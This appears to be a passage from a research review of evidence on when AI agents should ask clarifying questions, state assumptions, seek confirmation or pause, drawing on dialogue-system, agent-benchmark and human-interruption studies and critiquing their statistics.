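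The tasks in TheAgentCompany, the simulated office, were too hard to show much about when to ask. Even agents with full instructions scored at most 0.29, and every attempt at the constraint tasks failed. The advice to clarify the goal within the first tenth of a task is therefore based mainly on 18 pairs from MCP-Atlas.

### How firm the timing results are

Gulati and colleagues compared giving an agent missing information during a run with never giving it. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found statistically significant gains only when the information concerned goals or constraints, the agent reliably failed the task without it, and it arrived no later than 30 per cent of the way through the run. They did not find a sharp cut-off after which an answer becomes useless.

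The number of pairs also makes the experiment look larger than it is. Each task counts once per model, so the 18 pairs for missing goals on MCP-Atlas could come from as few as five tasks. On TheAgentCompany, there are 130 pairs, but 30 tasks and three models can give only 90. Some tasks with two missing facts probably count twice, although the paper says each counts only once. The team promises to release its code and data, which would settle whether they do.

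Agreement between different models' rankings across tasks and conditions is offered as evidence that timing depends on the task rather than the model. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.78 and 0.87 on TheAgentCompany and between 0.34 and 0.67 across all three tests. But models will also agree if they all find the same tasks hard, whether or not timing affects them similarly. The agreement is highest on the test where timing made the least difference, which suggests that task difficulty explains much of it.

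A more consistent finding is that late answers waste work. The researchers counted the actions that agents took before receiving the answer but didn't take in runs with full instructions. On SWE-Bench Pro, the average rose from 0.7 actions when the answer came at 10 per cent to 10.4 when it came at 90 per cent. On TheAgentCompany, the share of such actions rose from zero to 21.7 per cent, and on MCP-Atlas from 38.4 to 52.9 per cent. These figures overstate the waste, because an agent may learn something useful by exploring. Still, a user who pays for computing or waits for the result has reason to prefer early answers, even if the agent eventually succeeds.

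Being given a fact is also easier for the agent than asking for it, because the agent doesn't have to notice the gap, choose the right question or interpret a vague reply. The message supplying the fact may also make it more prominent than it was in the original instructions. That could help explain why agents that learned a missing input at 10 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro did better than agents that had it from the start, although the difference may also be chance. Gulati and colleagues therefore treat their curves as an upper limit on what a question could achieve.

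### When models ask

In a separate study, three models could ask questions in 300 sessions on seven TheAgentCompany tasks. A simulated user answered with the missing details.

| Model | Sessions with a question (%) | Average point of first question (% of run) | Successful sessions (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 52 | 43 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23 | 50 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | – | not reported |

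The models chose when to ask, but their instructions included a warning that critical information might be missing and a direction to ask for it. Without that warning, they would probably have asked less often.

According to the abstract, no model asks within the best period for any kind of information. But in the paper's analysis, GPT-5.2's average falls within the useful period for missing inputs, and Claude's is described as reasonable. Judged by the MCP-Atlas results, both models ask too late about missing goals, but these sessions used TheAgentCompany, where the timing of goal information made no clear difference. Percentages can also exaggerate the delay. In a run of four actions, a question at the second action comes at 50 per cent, even though the agent has done very little.

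Claude succeeded more often than GPT-5.2, even though it asked later and in fewer sessions. Its questions were also broader, while GPT-5.2 asked specific ones, such as whether to use fiscal or calendar data. The difference in success is therefore probably due more to the models' other abilities than to their questions.

Newer models also differ widely in how often they ask. Li and colleagues tested agents on computer tasks for simulated users. When the task required an action, such as sending an offer, GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 53.5 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 49.3 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 6.4 per cent. When the task only required finding information, the rates were 23.0, 11.8 and zero per cent. Many of the questions were requests for confirmation. Across nine models, agents asked in 78 per cent of action runs when the user wanted to review the work first,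 and in 16 per cent when the user simply wanted it done.

These rates don't show whether the questions came in time. *EgoUseBench* (2026) records whether the agent asked before it first selected an item on a website, which is more practical than measuring timing as a percentage of the run. There is also some evidence that models ask less as a conversation goes on. Liu and colleagues cite *ClarifyMT-Bench*, in which ten language models asked too rarely, and the problem got worse in longer dialogues.

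Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines 500,000 real sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), and less often to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13 per cent). Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. Users most often interrupted the agent to provide missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions). The forced-information experiment resembles these interruptions more than it resembles an agent's own questions.

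### Looking before asking

Asking before doing anything is the simplest way to get early answers, but it did not raise task completion when Li and colleagues forced GPT-6 Astra to do it. On requests in users' own words, average completion went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference that could be due to chance, while the number of steps rose from 28.1 to 37.6. On action tasks with complete instructions, completion fell from 0.583 to 0.472, with five runs going from success to failure and one from failure to success.

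The failures came from answers that added conditions that weren't in the original task. In another part of the study, an agent asked which year the user meant. Four simulated users replied 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed. A run with the original request and no question succeeded. The simulated users had invented the year, so the question wasn't the only cause. But an agent that checked the website first could have asked about a date that was available.

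*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) describes a way to separate these cases. The agent estimates how much of its uncertainty comes from the user's goal and how much would remain if the goal were clear. It then asks the user, checks with a tool, or acts. In the Cambridge case, only the user knows which area they want, but a search can show which areas have a room for three. If every available hotel is in the centre, the agent no longer needs to ask which area the user prefers, though it may still need to check that they will accept the centre.

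Looking first can also make a question easier to answer. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) examined agents that manage software systems and found that they readily asked when an instruction didn't specify its target. It suggests this is because the agent can see the candidates, such as several failed workspaces, and ask which one the user means. Models varied greatly in how often they asked. Claude Haiku asked in 38.3 or 44.5 per cent of all runs, depending on the harness, and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7 per cent.

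So the best time to ask is often after a brief search but before the first action that is hard to undo. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) applies a similar rule to evidence in a code repository. Its program lets an agent gather information freely but blocks actions that commit it to a solution until it has the evidence the task requires. A designer could use the same checkpoint for questions to the user. This checkpoint fits the commitment formula better than a fixed percentage of the run does, because an agent can read for half its run without committing to anything, or send an irreversible email in its first action. It is also consistent with MultiWOZ, where clerks asked questions early because they needed the answers to search.

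### What an interruption costs the user

The best moment for the agent to ask may be a bad one for the user, who may have started something else while waiting. Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?* (2004), interrupted 16 people as they edited text, summarised videos and searched the web. Each interruption was a full-screen window with a news paragraph, for which the person had to provide a headline. Some interruptions came between steps, such as after correcting a spelling mistake, and others in the middle of a step. Annoyance was 56 per cent higher at the worst moments than at the best, and frustration 49 per cent higher. The researchers found no effect on how long the main task took or how quickly people returned to it, but they measured time only to the nearest second.

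Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009) reports a Cardiff University experiment in which an interruption of just five seconds slightly slowed people's next step in a seven-step computer task.

People may make up for this by hurrying. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people played a personnel manager answering emails while a supervisor interrupted them about every two minutes. Not counting the interruptions themselves, they spent just over 20 minutes on the emails when interrupted and almost 23 when left alone, so they may not have finished any sooner. They made no more errors when interrupted, but they wrote somewhat shorter emails and reported more stress, about 9 on a 20-point scale instead of 7. Gulati and colleagues cite this study when discussing badly timed interruptions, but it didn't test timing. It compared questions related to the emails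 with unrelated ones and found no significant difference in working time. An agent can't assume that its question is harmless just because it concerns the user's task.

Studies of programming assistants also suggest that natural breaks are the best time to offer unrequested help. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional developers for five working days. The developers opened 52 per cent of the suggestions that appeared after they committed finished code. When suggestions appeared after they rejected an AI edit, they opened only 31 per cent and dismissed 62 per cent. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), programmers engaged with 53 per cent of 398 interventions and found 12 per cent disruptive, and help was again most effective overall at breaks between tasks. In both studies, the content of the help varied with the moment,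 so timing may not explain all of the difference.

Kuo and colleagues' assistant also stepped in when a developer had just submitted an ambiguous request, which is the closest case to a clarifying question. The developers engaged with 46 per cent of these 35 interventions. At that point the user has just finished writing the request and is probably still looking at the screen. In Anthropic's data from early 2026, half of Claude Code's turns ended within about 45 seconds, so many of its questions probably reached a user who hadn't moved on. The longest turns lasted more than 45 minutes. A question late in a turn that long may interrupt other work or go unanswered for some time, so the agent needs something it can safely do while it waits.

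## Stating assumptions and asking for confirmation

When nobody is there to answer a question, an agent can act on its best guess and tell the user: "I'm assuming you want to be in the centre." It can then continue unless the user objects, or wait for a yes. Checking an assumption is usually less work than answering an open question, but a stated assumption protects users only if they notice that it is wrong and say so.

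### Explicit and implicit confirmation

Telephone agents faced this choice decades ago, because speech recognition made so many mistakes that they had to check most of what callers said. *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues, 2001) analysed 120 calls that twenty people made to two Dutch train-timetable agents. Like the Italian train agents of 1995, they used explicit confirmation ("So you want to travel to Amsterdam?") and implicit confirmation, which is part of the next question ("When do you want to travel to Amsterdam?").

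When an agent mentions Amsterdam while asking for a travel time, it implicitly checks the city. If Amsterdam is right, the caller can just give a time, and the check takes no extra turn. If it is wrong, the caller has to reject part of the question while answering the rest, which people find difficult. One caller kept asking for Reuver while the agent proposed Winsum, then Utrecht, then Zutphen.

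| Caller's reply | Explicit, agent right | Explicit, agent wrong | Implicit, agent right | Implicit, agent wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length (words) | 1.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| Contains "no" or similar (%) | 0 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Corrects a detail (%) | 0 | 73 | 0 | 92 |
| Silence (%) | 0 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 10.3 |

Replies to implicit confirmations are longer to begin with because they also answer the next question, so the increase after a mistake is more informative than the total length. A mistake added 1.8 words to the reply after an explicit check and 3.9 after an implicit one. An implicit check is therefore a burden mainly when the agent is wrong, whereas an explicit check always takes an extra turn. *A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling* (Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg, 2004) similarly found that people preferred a single confirmation at the end when the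 dialogue contained no errors, and explicit confirmations when it did.

Krahmer and colleagues suggest starting with implicit checks and switching to explicit ones when a reply suggests a mistake. Listening for "no" isn't enough, since many callers corrected mistakes by just giving the right station. A simple learning program that used several features of the question and the reply detected mistakes with 97 per cent accuracy, compared with 68 per cent for always guessing that nothing was wrong. But the researchers had labelled those features by hand, whereas a live agent would have to extract them from the output of the same unreliable speech recogniser.

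Many agents chose how to respond based on the speech recogniser's confidence. They accepted what they heard at high confidence, repeated it back or asked about it at medium confidence, and rejected it at low confidence. Designers usually set these thresholds by intuition. In *Making grounding decisions*, Skantze (2007) derived them from dialogue data and the consequences of lost time and task failure. The value-of-information rule takes a similar approach to questions.

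### A classifier that catches missed details

Language models have a similar problem even when the user types. In *Know Your Mistakes*, Dey, Sun and colleagues (2025) built an "accountability model" to decide which beliefs an agent should check. Dey also co-wrote *Better Slow than Sorry*, and DARPA's FACT programme helped fund both papers.

A model that writes out the dialogue state can leave out a slot the user mentioned, add one they didn't, or put the wrong value in the right slot. Dey and colleagues consider wrong values a minor problem and target the other two errors. Omissions are hard to catch from the model's probabilities, because the model assigns no probability to a slot it never writes.

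They therefore add a small classifier to the language model. After the model has read the conversation, its internal representation of the last token is a list of numbers, φ. The classifier turns φ into one probability for each possible slot, of which MultiWOZ has 30:

p = σ(Wφ + b)

W and b are learned weights, and σ scales each result to between 0 and 1. A probability of 0.9 for *area* means the user has very probably specified an area. The language model separately writes the dialogue state as usual.

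The two parts learn together. The language model's loss, L_LM, is low when it gives a high probability to each token of the correct state. The classifier's loss compares each probability pₛ with the truth yₛ, which is 1 if the slot belongs in the state and 0 if it doesn't:

L_BCE = −(1/|S|) · Σ [yₛ log pₛ + (1 − yₛ) log(1 − pₛ)]

L = L_LM + λ · L_BCE

Here |S| is the number of slots. (The paper prints the last factor as 1 − log pₛ, apparently a misprint.) If the user mentioned an area, a probability of 0.81 adds 0.21 to the sum and 0.1 adds 2.30, so the loss heavily penalizes missing it. λ sets how much the classifier's errors count, and 0.25 worked best on MultiWOZ.

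After training, the program compares the classifier's probabilities with the written state. On MultiWOZ, it flags a written slot as a probable mistake if its probability is below 0.1, and an absent slot as a probable omission if its probability is at least 0.5. In a hypothetical example, a user asks for a hotel in the centre of Cambridge for three people, and the model misses the area and invents a restaurant preference. The probabilities flagged for these two errors come from similar errors in the paper.

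| Slot | Written state | Probability | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hotel: people | 3 | 0.98 | Keep |
| Hotel: area | Absent | 0.81 | Flag as missing |
| Hotel: price range | Absent | 0.03 | Leave blank |
| Restaurant: price range | Expensive | 0.02 | Flag as mistaken |

The agent can now correct itself by deleting the restaurant slot, appending "hotel-area" to the state and letting the language model fill in the value, which should be "centre". Or it can use a turn to ask, "Should the area be the centre?" If it does neither, it might book a hotel on the edge of town, and the user might accept the booking, assuming the agent had followed their request.

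### What the confirmations added

Dey and colleagues tested the method with three small open models. The table shows joint goal accuracy on MultiWOZ, the percentage of turns for which the entire dialogue state is correct.

| Model | Ordinary training | With classifier | Self-correction | Simulated confirmation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3 | 67.1 | 70.5 | 70.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.9 | 68.6 | 69.8 | 70.2 |
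| Gemma 7B | 62.1 | 65.1 | 66.3 | 66.3 |

Training with the classifier raised accuracy by almost three points before the program corrected anything, probably because φ now had to record which slots the user had mentioned. On Snips, a set of single commands to a voice assistant, the gain was 1.1 points for two models (eight more correct answers out of 700) and 0.4 for the third (three more). Models with ordinary training already got more than 91 per cent of these commands right, which left little room for improvement.

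Self-correction mostly fixes missing slots, but it sometimes adds invented ones. With Gemma, the share of turns with a missing slot fell from 28.8 to 15.1 per cent after training with the classifier and self-correction, while the share with an invented slot rose from 6.4 to 16.1 per cent.

GPT-4o mini played the user in the confirmations. Given the conversation and a flagged detail, it agreed or disagreed that the detail belonged in the state. This did only 0.05 to 0.37 percentage points better than self-correction, a gain of at most about 27 of 7,368 turns. The simulated user added little because it had no goal of its own and was just a second model rereading the same text. Dey and colleagues expect a cooperative person to do better, which is plausible because a person knows what they meant.

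Asking a real person to confirm assumptions might also expose a weakness in the measure. In one test dialogue, the agent offered a train from Cambridge and the user asked for a later one. Self-correction then added Cambridge as the departure station, which counts as an error because the user had never named it. A real traveller would probably confirm Cambridge if asked, and the score would fall even though the agent had learned the correct station.

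The interruptions would be fairly rare, because at the chosen threshold the program fills in a missing slot in about 7.5 per cent of turns, or roughly once in every two dialogues. An agent that asks could use a lower threshold than one that corrects itself, because the user can reject the false alarms. Dey and colleagues present this as a way to prevent overreliance, but their experiment did not test that. They measured the accuracy of the state and generated no replies or bookings for a user to rely on. The classifier also checks only what the user has said. If the Cambridge traveller never mentions an area, a perfect classifier gives *area* a low probability and the agent has nothing to confirm.

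### Making people examine a plan

Agents that do longer tasks often show the user a plan first, which is a natural place to state assumptions. To get people to examine such a plan, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested what they call cognitive forcing functions, steps that make users think before they can go on.

They recruited 214 people in the UK and the US for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. In each task, the participant saw an AI-generated plan and the draft based on it, rated how ready both were to use, went through the forcing step, rated both again and wrote feedback. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps) that carried over into the draft. Each participant stayed in one of four conditions throughout.

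| Condition | People | What they had to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60 | Click "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Pick a step of the plan and infer what the AI had assumed |
| What-if | 50 | Pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed |
| Both | 59 | The assumptions prompt, then the what-if prompt |

Participants had to work out the plan's assumptions, which it didn't state, by choosing from suggested answers or writing their own. This takes more thought than reading a sentence that begins "I'm assuming", so the results may not apply to assumptions that are stated outright.

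Ghosh and colleagues counted a response as overreliant if the participant's feedback accepted a flawed plan or draft. They plot the rates but don't report the numbers. Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with the what-if prompt. This was the only significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.008), so neither prompt differed significantly from no prompt. Accuracy, which also counts sound drafts that people wrongly rejected, was higher with the assumptions prompt than with the what-if prompt (p = 0.04), and no other difference was significant after correction.

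Overall workload did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.39). Participants found the assumptions prompt less mentally demanding than the two prompts together (p = 0.01), yet they rated the pair as more helpful than either prompt alone. In separate interviews with 12 people, one participant said that looking for assumptions revealed that the plan favoured one stakeholder's view, although the task hadn't asked for that. Another preferred no prompt so they could concentrate on the task.

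The paper's main claim, that the assumptions prompt reduces overreliance without adding workload, is therefore stronger than its evidence. A second analysis, which adjusts for the task and participants' traits, reverses the ranking, putting accuracy at 33 per cent with the assumptions prompt, 52 with no prompt and 58 with the what-if prompt. Ghosh and colleagues call the two analyses consistent. Perhaps the second analysis reports the rate of wrong judgements instead of right ones, since the order of task difficulty is reversed too. In that case it would favour the assumptions prompt.

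The group sizes are another reason for doubt. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the conditions in rotation, so the groups should have started out the same size, but 60 people finished with no prompt and only 45 with the assumptions prompt. If the least patient quarter of the assumptions group quit, the rest would look more careful even if the prompt had no effect on them.

### Stating compared with asking

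I have not yet found a study with people in which the same agent either states an assumption or asks about the same missing fact. In simulations by İnan and colleagues, stating assumptions did about as well as asking on bookings and much worse on household tasks, where the agent needed facts it didn't have. This fits the fact that stating an assumption can only test a guess, while an open question can also bring in an answer the agent hadn't thought of.

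Stating assumptions works better than asking questions when an agent has a lot to check. The user can skim a list of five assumptions in one message and object to one, whereas five questions need five answers. *Lexical Acquisition during Dialogues through Implicit Confirmation* (Komatani, Ono and colleagues, 2022) also found that repeating the same type of question annoys users. One version of OpenAI's Model Spec, reproduced in *SpecEval* (2025), advises that a trivial question may be better as an assumption the user can correct.

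Current models differ in how far they follow this advice. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks with a simulated user. GPT and Claude models, except the smaller versions, tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen and Google models often filled the gaps without saying so. In one of the paper's examples, a traveller who relies on public transport books a room before discovering that the travel plan assumes a car. Stating that assumption in the plan could have prevented the mistake, provided the traveller read it.

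People are less likely to read a long list of assumptions carefully, because most of the items are harmless. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes an agent that turns engineering briefs into specifications. In one condition, it noted an assumption in five of six wrong specifications, but also in 19 of 41 right ones. So about 21 per cent of the specifications with a noted assumption were wrong, compared with 4 per cent of the rest. An engineer who checked every specification with a noted assumption would find nothing wrong about four times in five.

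The same work also combined the two moves by letting the agent ask only about items it had tagged as assumed. This stopped it from asking needless questions about complete briefs, but it often didn't ask about the tagged items either, and three previously correct outcomes were lost. An agent can evidently record that it is guessing and still not act on it. A program could require the agent to resolve every tagged item that would change the design, but this wasn't tested here and might produce too many questions.

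### When silence means consent

An agent that states an assumption and carries on is treating silence as agreement. How safe this is depends on how often users correct a wrong statement. Call that share r, and let p be the probability that the assumption is right. If users never object to a correct statement, then after a silence:

P(right | silence) = p / [p + (1 − p)(1 − r)]

The next table uses the gains from asking in the earlier Cambridge example, before subtracting the burden on the user. Stating an assumption achieves only a share r of these gains, where r is the share of wrong statements that users correct. For illustration, suppose r is 60 per cent.

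| Agent's belief in the centre | Gain from asking | Gain from stating | Probability of being right after silence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 6 | 3.6 | 79% |
| 95% | 0.75 | 0.45 | 98% |

At 60 per cent confidence, stating the assumption is better only if it saves the user more than 2.4 points of trouble. At 95 per cent, a saving of 0.3 points is enough. An agent should therefore tend to ask when it is unsure and state its assumption when it is fairly confident, unless a mistake would be so serious that even a small risk justifies waiting for a yes. For example, it can more safely treat silence as agreement when booking a room with free cancellation than one the user can't cancel.

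*Requesting confirmation*, a design guide from the speech-software company Nuance, gives similar advice for implicit confirmation. It recommends the method when confidence is high and considers the consequences of an error, because users may not notice the mistake or may feel unsure or reluctant about correcting it.

Even silence can be a sign that the agent has misunderstood. One of the Dutch callers asked to travel on the first day of Christmas, and the agent asked what time they wanted to leave on July 12. The caller said nothing. The agent apologised for not understanding and asked about July 12 again. The percentages that Krahmer and colleagues report amount to nine silent turns. Six of these followed a check that contained a mistake, although only a third of all checks did. Nine turns are too few to establish a firm rule, but a confused caller may well go quiet.

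The callers who spoke corrected 92 per cent of wrong implicit checks. This figure overstates r, because Krahmer and colleagues first excluded 44 exchanges, including those in which the caller accepted a wrong result. The rate may be lower still in text, where users can skip a sentence, whereas callers have to hear the question to answer it. Researchers could at least vary r in simulations. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) includes simulated users who do not correct an agent's wrong inference.

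If nobody reads the statement, r is zero and silence gives the agent no evidence that its belief is right. A belief that was 60 per cent likely to be right stays at 60 per cent. The user is then unprotected, even though the transcript shows that the agent disclosed its guess. Requiring the user to click "yes" makes the statement harder to overlook, but people can click without reading. Open questions at least require an answer, though Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Clear?* that people who had answered clarifying questions spent less time checking the result.

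An assumption the user doesn't read does the most damage when later work depends on it. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents handling long sequences of requests failed far more often when a request built on an earlier, unrepaired mistake. After a repair, they were as reliable as if the mistake had never happened. False alarms did much less harm, since rejecting one correct result in ten lowered completion by at most two points. These results suggest that an agent about to build on a guess should stop for explicit confirmation rather than mention the guess in passing.

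## Pauses, hesitations and delayed replies

An agent can also slow a dialogue without asking or stating anything, simply by taking longer. İnan and colleagues didn't test pauses in their agents, so the evidence comes from experiments with people, in which "pause" can mean three different things. (In the first example, the colon marks a sound that the agent draws out.)

| Kind of pause | Example | What it might improve |
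| --- | --- | --- |
| Hesitation within speech | "Your hotel is nea:r … the station" | How well the listener follows and remembers |
| Delay before a reply | The agent has its answer but holds it back for some seconds | How the user judges the answer, or what the user does while waiting |
| Computing time | The agent compares more hotels before it answers | The answer itself |

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, point out that users of current assistants often choose between a quick model and a slower one that reasons longer to be more accurate. If the slower one picks a better hotel, the improvement comes from the reasoning, not from the user's wait. Delaying a finished answer can affect only what the user thinks or does, not the quality of the answer. A hesitation may help a listener take in what the agent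 is saying, but readers need it less because they can reread.

A hesitation can also cover real computing time. In *Managing Human-Robot Engagement with Forecasts and… um… Hesitations*, Bohus and Horvitz describe a robot that gives directions beside the lifts in an office building. The robot has trouble telling when a conversation is over, because a person who turns to look where it is pointing moves much like one who is about to leave. A model trained on earlier conversations estimates the probability that the person will leave in the next few seconds. When its turn comes, the robot carries on if this probability is low, slowly says "So…" and extends an arm if it is somewhat higher, and stays silent if it is higher still. Above a final threshold, it ends the conversation.

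While the robot hesitates, its sensors keep collecting information that it can use to choose between asking "Anything else I can do for you?" and saying goodbye. Waiting, like asking a question, is worthwhile only if it might change what the robot does next. A text-based agent that already has all the information it needs gains nothing this way.

### Waiting for a distracted listener

Researchers at Bielefeld University in Germany used hesitations to help the listener instead. Their agent was an animated face on a kitchen screen in a smart apartment, and a webcam let it estimate where a person was looking. In their design, the agent starts to hesitate when the listener looks away and resumes its sentence as soon as they look back. Until then, it works through four steps:

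1. It draws out a sound in one of the next five words. It prefers short grammatical words such as "and", and within them the sounds *m* and *n*, because people tend to stretch these too.
2. It stays silent for up to one second.
3. It says "uhm", which signals a longer delay than "uh".
4. It stays silent for up to another second.

If the listener still hasn't looked back, the agent needs another rule, such as waiting, repeating its last words or carrying on. The sequence begins with lengthened sounds, the least noticeable kind of hesitation. Even trained annotators miss up to 80 per cent of the lengthened sounds that a partly automatic method can find in recordings.

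The program uses recorded speech to decide how far to stretch a sound. It takes the sound's average duration and standard deviation, draws 10,000 random durations from a normal distribution with those values, and divides the longest by the average. The researchers then multiplied the result by 1.5 because the stretching was otherwise barely audible. If an *n* lasts 80 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, the longest draw will be about 157 milliseconds. The program would therefore stretch the sound to about twice its average length, or three times after the multiplication. This adds only about 0.16 seconds, so any longer wait has to come from the later steps.

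The main experiment left out the "uhm" because it caused clicks and swallowed neighbouring words. Instead, the agent drew out a sound and then stayed silent until the person looked back, as in "Someone used the washing machine an:d … opened the detergent drawer."

The drawer was one of seven places where treats might be hidden. Participants heard the whole list and then searched from memory, naming each place aloud before looking there. To make sure everyone looked away at times, the researchers lit up a door handle, sent someone into the room and played two seconds of music. Participants first took a memory test with ten spoken words. Seventeen then heard the fluent agent and 14 heard the hesitating one.

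| Average result | Fluent agent | Hesitating agent | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiding places remembered, out of 7 | 5.71 | 6.36 | 0.065 |
| "Efficiency" | 1.50 | 1.22 | 0.11 |
| Rating of the speech quality, 1 to 5 | 2.53 | 1.36 | 0.0004 |

Listeners remembered on average about two thirds of a place more with the hesitating agent, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The analysis controlled for their memory scores, gender and age.

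The efficiency figures are harder to interpret. Efficiency is meant to measure how well people did relative to their own memory. The researchers define it as the memory score divided by the share of places found, which would make a lower number better. But the fluent group found 82 per cent of the places on average, so an efficiency of 1.50 would imply a memory score of roughly 120 per cent. If the researchers instead divided the share of places found by the memory score, the hesitating agent's listeners did worse relative to their memory, not better.

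The researchers also repeated the analysis with four more people, who had heard a version of the agent that did say "uhm". The p-value fell to 0.0504 for the places remembered and 0.02 for efficiency. They took this as a sign of a real effect, but they added these people after seeing the first result, and these people had heard a different version of the agent. The experiment also can't show whether the timing of the pauses mattered, because an agent that paused equally often at random moments would have given people as much extra time to memorise the list.

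Thirteen of the 18 people who heard hesitations complained about the sound, though ratings of the agent's likeability and intelligence didn't differ significantly. Earlier versions that fell silent instead had seemed less friendly, and in one case rude. When 44 other people rated prepared recordings online, they gave the hesitant speech 2.96 and the fluent speech 3.28, but the difference wasn't significant. So the live audio faults may have bothered people more than the hesitations did.

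### Pausing at the right moment

An agent has a stronger reason to stop talking when the user is driving. In *Situationally Aware In-Car Information Presentation Using Incremental Speech Generation* (2014), Kousidis, Kennington and colleagues had 17 people drive along a simulated five-lane road while a voice read out calendar entries, each with a day, time, activity, place and companion. Now and then a green light signalled that the driver should change lanes. In some trials the voice stopped when the light came into view and resumed once the car was back in the middle lane, and in others it kept talking. Afterwards the driver had to say whether a detail, such as "Friday", was right or wrong.

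| Situation | Correct answers about the entry (%) | Failed lane changes (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech without a lane change | 93.9 | – |
| Lane change without speech | – | 5.4 |
| Lane change, speech pauses | 90.7 | 5.2 |
| Lane change, speech continues | 84.3 | 8.3 |

The gap in memory is larger than the gap in correct answers, because a driver who remembers nothing still gets half the questions right by guessing. If *k* is the share of details that drivers remember, the share of correct answers is k + (1 − k)/2. By this estimate, they remembered 81 per cent when the speech paused and 69 per cent when it continued. The design also put the pausing voice at a disadvantage. Kennington, Kousidis and colleagues (2014) explain in *Better Driving and Recall When In-car Information Presentation Uses Situationally-Aware Incremental Speech* that most questions concerned the day or time, which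 the voice tended to give before the interruption and which people found harder to remember.

The driving result is less secure. It is based on 15 failures in 180 trials with continuous speech and 9 in 174 with pauses. A simple comparison of these totals would not be significant, although Kousidis and colleagues report p = 0.012 from a model that covers all three lane-change conditions and allows for differences between drivers.

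Only three of the 17 drivers preferred the voice that paused. Nine preferred the one that kept talking, partly because they couldn't control when the pausing voice stopped and resumed, so a satisfaction score would have favoured the voice with the worse results. But the benefit of pausing probably depends on the competing task. The voice paused during a manoeuvre that needed the driver's attention, and a person reading a hotel offer at a desk usually has no comparable task.

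In *The Attention-Hesitation Model*, Richter (2021) developed the Bielefeld approach over five rounds of experiments in a smart home. The third round added a practical task, preparing ingredients for cooking, and the fourth added lengthened sounds. People did significantly better on some practical tasks in the last three rounds, but in rounds two to four they rated the hesitating agent lower. Repetitions could annoy them, and in more complex scenarios they sometimes took a silence to mean the agent had finished.

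The final model uses eye contact and signs from the task to distinguish inattentive people who have stopped engaging from those who are having trouble understanding. In the first case it hesitates, with lengthened sounds, silences and drawn-out vowels. In the second it repeats what it said, again with lengthening. Richter reports that this combination improved task performance without harming the interaction. The improvement may come partly from the repetition, which, unlike a pause, lets a listener who missed the name of a hotel hear it again.

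### When a hesitation sounds like a refusal

Hesitations also carry meaning. If someone answers an invitation with "um, I'll tell you later", people may take it as a polite no. Chen and Yao (2026), in *To 'errr' is robot*, tested whether people interpret a robot's hesitations the same way. They showed 63 people videos of a humanoid robot answering a person's requests and questions, sometimes fluently and sometimes with hesitations. In a later memory test, the viewers were significantly more likely to remember the hesitant answers as rejections.

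Another 59 people heard the same conversations presented as exchanges between two humans and showed the same bias. Chen and Yao found no difference in the size of the bias between the two experiments. The participants watched or listened to other people's conversations, so unlike real users, they couldn't ask what the speaker meant.

A booking agent that adds "um" to sound natural can mislead users. Suppose a traveller asks whether the hotel can hold a room until midnight, and the agent replies, "Um … I'll check with them." The traveller may conclude that the hotel won't do it and book elsewhere. The "um" was meant only to buy time, and the agent's record of the dialogue will contain no sign that the traveller misunderstood it.

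The effect of an "um" also depends on the voice. Listeners normally react faster to a word after a human "um" than after a silence, but in 2014 experiments with synthetic speech, they reacted more slowly after an "um". Synthetic voices have improved since then, so this drawback may have shrunk, but a more human voice could also strengthen the impression of reluctance.

### Delaying a reply that is ready

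Tan and colleagues tested delay on its own. They gave 240 people in the US a chat assistant based on GPT-4o and assigned each person a wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of every reply. The program requested each reply immediately and then held it back. After the first word, the text appeared at the same speed for everyone. During the wait, people saw a pulsing cursor but no message suggesting that the assistant was thinking.

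Half the participants did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and half did advisory ones, such as improving a reply to a friend who wanted to become an artist. Each person completed three tasks and then rated the assistant on seven qualities. The table shows the ratings for thoughtfulness and the share of people who said they noticed a delay.

| Wait for the first word | Thoughtfulness, 1 to 7 | Noticed a delay (%) |
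| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 seconds | 5.76 | 27 |
| 9 seconds | 6.09 | 66 |
| 20 seconds | 6.11 | 82 |

The 2-second replies scored significantly lower than the 9-second and 20-second replies, by about a third of a point. Usefulness ratings differed significantly only between 2 seconds (6.19) and 9 seconds (6.44), although according to the abstract, the 2-second group also gave lower ratings than the 20-second group. Ratings of clarity, relevance, understanding, trust and how well the replies met expectations didn't vary significantly with the wait.

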